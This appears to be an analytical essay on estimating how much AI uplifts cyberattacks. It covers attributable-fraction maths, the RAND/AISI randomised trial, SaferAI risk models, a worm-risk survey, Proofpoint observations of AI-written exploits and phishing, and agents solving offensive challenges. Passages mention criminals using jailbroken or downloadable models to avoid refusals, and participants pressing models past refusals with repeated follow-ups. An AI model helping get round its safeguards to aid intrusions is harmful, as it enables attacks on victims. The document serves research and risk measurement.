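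A compulsory question about AI would not solve the problem alone, because victims often can't report AI use if they can't tell whether the attacker used it. The form would need to allow "don't know" and ask for the evidence behind a "yes". Mandatory reporting could still help a great deal with the other missing quantities. If nearly every infrastructure operator reports the attacks it detects, those reports would be close to the fully reported data that the tuberculosis model lacked. Analysts could compare them with voluntary reports from the same sectors to estimate how many victims normally stay silent. Analysts would have to start a new data series when the rule takes effect, because reports will jump even if attacks don't increase.

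## From AI use to uplift: how much AI changed the outcome

Even a complete list of cyberattacks that correctly recorded which attackers used AI wouldn't measure uplift, because it wouldn't show what those attackers would have achieved without AI.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they know how many people smoke and want to know how many deaths smoking causes. Their formula for the attributable fraction works for attacks too:

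attributable fraction = p(R − 1) ÷ (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the share of attackers who use AI, and R is the ratio of their attack rate to what it would be without AI. Suppose 100 attackers would each carry out ten attacks a year without AI, for a total of 1,000. If 81 of them use AI (p = 0.81) and it raises their attack rate by 5% (R = 1.05), they carry out about 40 extra attacks, or 4% of the new total. If AI doubles their attack rate (R = 2), they carry out 810 extra attacks, or 45% of the new total.

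The 81% comes from the withdrawn MIT Sloan paper on ransomware. So even if that paper had been right about who used AI, AI could have caused 4% of the attacks or 45%. (Strictly, the paper's figure was a share of attacks and not of attackers. If c is the share of attacks that AI-using groups carry out, the formula becomes c(R − 1) ÷ R, which gives 4% and 40%.)

### What the formula assumes

The most important assumption is that R measures what AI caused. Suppose the groups that adopted AI were already twice as active as the others, and AI changed nothing. An analyst comparing the two sets would get an R of 2 and conclude that AI caused 45% of attacks, when the true share is zero. This mistake is easy to make because more capable and richer groups can usually try new tools first. The comparison can also understate AI's effect. If struggling beginners adopt AI first, they may still be less active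 than everyone else even after AI has helped them a great deal.

The formula also assumes that AI-using attackers don't take victims from other attackers. If AI lets one gang reach a badly protected company a day before another gang would have, the first gang's count goes up but the total doesn't. People who would never have attacked anyone without AI have no earlier attack rate to multiply, so an analyst would have to count their attacks separately.

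R also depends on which outcome is measured. For successful attacks, R is the factor by which AI changes the number of attempts, multiplied by the factor by which it changes the success rate. If an attacker using AI sends ten times as many emails, each half as likely to work, R is 5. If AI makes attackers less effective overall, R is below 1 and the attributable fraction is negative.

### Comparing trends

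One way to estimate the effect of AI is to compare how much two kinds of attack grow after a new model appears, one that the model should help with and one that it shouldn't affect. Suppose a new model can write good Finnish, and phishing in Finnish then rises by 80% while phishing in English rises by 20%. If the two would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the model multiplied Finnish phishing by 1.8 ÷ 1.2, or 1.5. This number equals 1 + p(R − 1), so the attributable fraction is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 33%, and we can calculate it without knowing which attackers used the model. But criminals also use AI to write English emails, so the comparison would measure only the extra effect on Finnish.

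*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) used this design to study defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's terms exclude companies controlled from China, so Mosk used Chinese technology firms as the main comparison group. Both groups' disclosures of flaws stayed close to their 2025 averages until early 2026. Disclosures by the firms with access then more than doubled relative to those by the Chinese firms.

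Mosk also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. The extra disclosures alone could explain a fall of this size, because if a firm discloses three times as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the share falls by two-thirds. In the comparison with large non-Chinese firms, the number of exploited flaws didn't change. The study is therefore good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that they hurt them.

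The Chinese firms also had their own AI models. Mosk points out that the results therefore measure the effect of access to Mythos compared with other AI tools, not compared with no AI. A similar study of attackers would now have the same limitation, because most of them have access to a chatbot.

### Outages and bans

An outage at an AI company takes a model away from many attackers at once, for reasons unrelated to their plans. If attacks fall during the outage and recover afterwards, AI probably caused some of them.

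Comparing attack counts during AI outages with normal counts could reveal only large effects. Suppose defenders normally record 1,000 attacks over the length of an outage. Chance alone can move that count by about 60 in either direction. If AI causes 4% of attacks, even an outage of every AI service would prevent only about 40, too few to distinguish from chance, whereas the drop would be obvious if AI causes 45%. Attackers can also switch to another company's model, wait a few hours or send emails they wrote last week, so a flat count wouldn't show that AI has no effect. Outages should work best for studying agents, which stop in the middle of an attack when their model goes offline.

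Bans last longer, but developers don't choose accounts at random. They tend to ban people during periods of unusually high activity, which would probably have fallen anyway. It would be fairer to compare accounts just above and just below the threshold for a ban. Researchers would also need to follow both groups after they left the service, which is difficult when people don't give their real names.

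### The RAND trial

Randomised trials deal directly with differences in ability, because chance decides who gets AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on challenges that involved attacking networks, exploiting operating systems and finding software flaws. Half of them could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

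The challenges formed three attack chains, each a series of steps leading to a complete attack. On the easiest chain, AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the uplift was zero. If there were about 40 novices in each group, chance could move the difference by about 20 points either way, so an observed difference of 18 points would be compatible with no effect or with an effect of nearly 40 points. The harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because a test that everyone fails can't show whether a little help made a difference.

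Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These estimates are also uncertain, and they lose some of the benefit of randomisation because they include only people who finished. If AI helped some slow participants finish when they would otherwise have given up, their times would make the estimates understate how much AI helped.

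Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as help with getting started, through basic knowledge, motivation or both. For real crime, help with getting started could matter more than help with finishing faster, because it might increase the number of people who try.

### How far trial results apply to criminals

The participants worked on exercises in limited time. A criminal can spend weeks on a method, pick the easiest targets out of a thousand, and fail at most of them without losing much. A small rise in the chance of success per attempt could therefore matter more to a criminal than to someone with one exercise to finish.

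Refusals probably reduced the measured uplift. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Criminals who use a jailbroken or downloadable model would face fewer refusals, though their model might be weaker.

Other differences make trials overstate uplift. An exercise contains a flaw planted for participants to find, and usually nobody is watching for intruders. Real attackers can also buy passwords and ready-made tools, so they may need AI less than a participant in the control group would. A criminal who breaks into a network must still turn that access into money, and capture-the-flag challenges, in which people hack a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, don't measure that step.

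NeuroGrid, a 72-hour hacking contest with 36 challenges, gives some evidence about how much AI helps people who already compete at hacking. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. About 73% of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the others. The teams registered in one category or the other, so the gap may exist because the AI teams were more skilled or motivated, although the article calls the dataset controlled.

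Reports of the contest also disagree about who gained most. Help Net Security reports that the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand reports weaker results for less skilled teams and says that elite teams with AI completed up to 4.1 times as much work in the same time. Both could be right, because AI could help weak teams to solve something and strong teams to work faster. Any comparison of how much AI helps beginners and experts therefore has to specify which measure it uses.

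### From a benchmark score to a yearly loss

Nobody can run a trial with real ransomware gangs, so some researchers build risk models. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the research organisation SaferAI and its collaborators model nine kinds of attack. For each, they multiply the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes.

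To estimate an attack's chance of success, they divide the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK and multiply the chances of completing each step. They then estimate how those chances change when the attacker has an AI that can solve tasks of a certain difficulty. The tasks come from the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The model Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five different experts, also gave estimates for all nine scenarios.

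The table shows each step of the model for the small-company scenario. The first column gives the published values without AI. The second gives the results for attackers with the best AI of late 2025, calculated by multiplying the simulated experts' most likely values.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% |
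| Successful attacks per year | 128 | about 280 |
| Damage per successful attack | $815,000 | about $915,000 |
| Damage per year | $104 million | about $260 million |

Rounding explains why the published total without AI is $102 million. With AI, the damage rises about 2.5-fold, mostly because attempts succeed more often. The model assumes that every attacker in the scenario uses AI, so p is 1. R for successful attacks is about 2.2, so AI would account for a little over half of them.

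These results depend heavily on how one combines the estimates. SaferAI's method draws values from each expert's whole range, multiplies them, and repeats this 100,000 times. The most common result with AI is a total of about $103 million, and the middle 90% of results run from $9 million to $1.7 billion. Comparing the $103 million with the $102 million for attackers without AI is meaningless, because the first number is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the second is a product of best guesses. Their similarity therefore doesn't show that AI adds nothing. SaferAI instead compares averages, which rise a great deal if experts consider a few terrible outcomes possible. The human experts expected much larger increases in this scenario than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times larger.

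In two of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was lower with late-2025 AI than without it: espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower ranges than those in the baseline, which cut off some of the highest values and lowered the average. So part of the drop probably comes from the method.

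The report on the models warns against using the numbers directly for decisions. It also holds defences constant and assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's introduction to the work, raised a more basic objection. The commenter suspected that asking experts directly about total damage would give better answers, because attackers respond to profit. If an attack becomes very lucrative, the number of attempts might rise sharply, and estimates of one factor at a time could easily miss that.

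### Testing the models against incidents

SaferAI says it has not yet validated its models against real incidents, but its report includes a rough check of its estimates for attacks without AI. It estimates that each group of ten people would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people who carry out such attacks for ransomware gangs collected as much per person, victims would pay about $600 million a year. That is reasonably close to the $813 million in payments that the analysis company Chainalysis counted in 2024.

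The same check on the AI column gives a testable prediction of about $5 million per group, or $1.5 billion in total, even if no new groups appear. If nearly all ransomware groups came to use AI and payments stayed near $800 million, then either the model overstates uplift or better defences and victims' refusal to pay are offsetting it. Separate data on attempts and on the share of victims who pay could help distinguish these explanations.

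Total cybercrime losses are useless for estimating how much AI adds, because the addition can be too small to detect in the total. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses an estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues, $500 billion a year, as its baseline for harm. The $155 million that AI adds in the small-company scenario is 0.03% of that.

Insurance claims provide more specific evidence. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) found that no claim the insurer received in the first half of 2026 pointed to a fully automated attack or to an attack that exploited a flaw discovered by a frontier model. This counts against any model that predicted many such losses by then, though investigators might have missed AI's role. In *AI is reshaping cyber risk*, Resilience adds that AI is making phishing and similar tricks dramatically more effective. Claims alone can't establish that, because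 failed attempts don't lead to claims, and calculating a success rate requires counting the failures.

### A model of computer worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, model a rarer and much more expensive kind of attack, in which worms destroy or encrypt data as they spread. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Their model combines attackers' ability, their willingness to release such a worm and the damage it would do.

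They argue that the main obstacle is what they call an elite exploit, a method that lets a worm take over widely used software without anybody clicking on anything. Their best evidence is that attackers did the rest quickly once someone else had supplied such exploits. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the National Security Agency had developed, and attackers used them in both worms within two months.

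Halstead and Righetti then surveyed cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering each round. They asked about a scenario in which anyone can download an AI without safeguards that enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. According to their model, this would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. Two direct estimates put the risk at about three to five times its previous level.

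For such rare events, even a small change in probability can greatly change the expected damage. If the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm rose from 5% to 15%, for example, the expected yearly damage would rise by $1 billion. Incident data could hardly detect that rise. The chance of a year without a worm would only fall from 95% to 85%, so one quiet year would be very weak evidence for the lower risk. Even ten quiet years in a row would be only about three times as likely under the lower risk as under the higher one.

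### Attacks that AI made worse

Proofpoint, an email security company, has published unusually direct evidence that AI can harm attackers' work. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports on a talk that Selena Larson, a principal threat researcher at the company, gave in Dublin on 11 November 2026. Larson called it "marketing nonsense" to claim that AI automatically makes attackers as good as the best experts.

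Her most useful example is TA4903, a group that impersonates American government agencies, because Proofpoint had watched it before and after it adopted AI. The group's emails used to be sophisticated, but now the text often doesn't match the subject line or the attachment, and sometimes the emails have no text at all. Many of its fake websites look alike, which makes them easier to recognise. Proofpoint also often finds malicious programs that don't work, with comments describing something quite different from what the code does. In attacks on Chrome flaws first seen in August 2026, criminals had models write exploits from the published notes on the fixes. The exploits often misbehaved and were noisy enough for defenders to spot easily.

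These examples come without counts, so we can't tell from them whether AI weakened most attacks or a few memorable ones. They are also the cases in which AI use is easiest to recognise. An empty email or a program that contradicts its own comments reveals that the attacker used AI, while a competent AI-written email looks like any other email. A sample of recognisable AI use will therefore contain too large a share of bad work.

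Worse emails don't necessarily mean less crime if AI lets TA4903 send enough of them. Larson accepts that AI has increased the speed and scale of campaigns. The talk is good evidence that AI doesn't always improve an attack, but it doesn't show that R is below 1, even for TA4903.

### Speed, scale, cost, skill and success

Much of the disagreement about uplift comes from people measuring different things. Larson was talking mainly about quality. *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), THE Journal's summary of research published around a security conference in August, concludes that attackers are using familiar methods faster and on a larger scale, which can be true even if Larson is also right.

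Speed matters only if it changes the outcome. An intruder who steals a database in one hour instead of six gains nothing if the victim takes 14 days to notice. If defenders respond in two hours, however, the faster theft could succeed where the slower one would fail.

**Scale** is probably where AI has had its largest effects so far, although attackers could also have tried many of the 1,200 sites in the autumn 2026 campaign with ordinary hacking tools. AI has also greatly increased the scale at which defenders can work. THE Journal describes a system from Unit 42 that analysed 3,915 open-source projects in two months and confirmed 14,090 flaws, nearly all previously unreported. Attackers with a similar system could presumably find many of the same flaws.

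Cost determines which victims are worth attacking. In the autumn 2026 campaign, the AI cost an estimated $50 per successful break-in. If a human attacker had the same 8% success rate but spent $1,000 of working time on each attempt, they would need to make $12,500 from each victim to break even. Cheaper attempts can therefore expose small businesses that were previously not worth attacking, even if AI is no better at breaking in. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, says that the costs of AI in cybersecurity may favour attackers, since defenders also have to pay to fix what they find.

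The evidence conflicts most on **skill**. In the RAND trial, novices gained more than technical participants, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Beginners on criminal forums, however, mostly got little use out of chatbots, partly because they couldn't tell when an answer was wrong. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that flawed reasoning and broken code reduced participants' trust in AI, especially among those who knew more about such contests. A beginner who keeps trusting the model may waste hours on a method that can't work.

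**Success rate** is the hardest to measure outside a trial, because it requires counting failures and comparing with similar attempts made without AI.

### Estimates go out of date quickly

A few months after RAND finished its trial in January 2026, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple instructions with no real hacking knowledge and stepped in only when programs froze. In the original trial, participants had eight hours and the help of a chatbot, and almost none finished the harder challenges.

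The difference is too large for the lack of randomisation to matter much. If hardly anyone can finish a challenge in eight hours and an agent finishes it in one, the agent clearly adds something. The size of the effect on real beginners is less certain, since some would struggle to install the agent. Some of the times and costs may also be too low, because one model used progress that another had made on the target. The targets were practice systems that nobody was defending.

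AISI measures progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. RAND published its trial in May 2026, nine months after the newest models in the trial came out. At the faster rate, the length of the tasks that models could complete would have grown about fourfold in that time.

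Expert forecasts have become outdated just as fast. In the worm survey, the median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Mythos existed, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. Mosk cites AISI tests in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts, though these tests also had no active defenders.

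Uplift doesn't rise smoothly as models become able to do longer tasks. If an attack has ten essential steps and a beginner can't do the last one, a model that helps with the first nine adds no successful attacks, but a slightly better model that can do all ten may add many. A trial held just before that point would correctly find almost no uplift, but its finding would be badly wrong within months. Real attackers may also lag behind the best models, because many use cheap or downloadable ones. An estimate of R should therefore include the date, the name of the model and a description of who was using it.

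Sperisen and colleagues showed that rerunning the same challenges with each new model costs very little. Once a model solves them all, though, the challenges can't measure further improvement. The researchers recommend tests in which people actively defend the system, which would be more realistic but much more expensive. The results would also depend on how skilled the defenders were and whether they had AI too.
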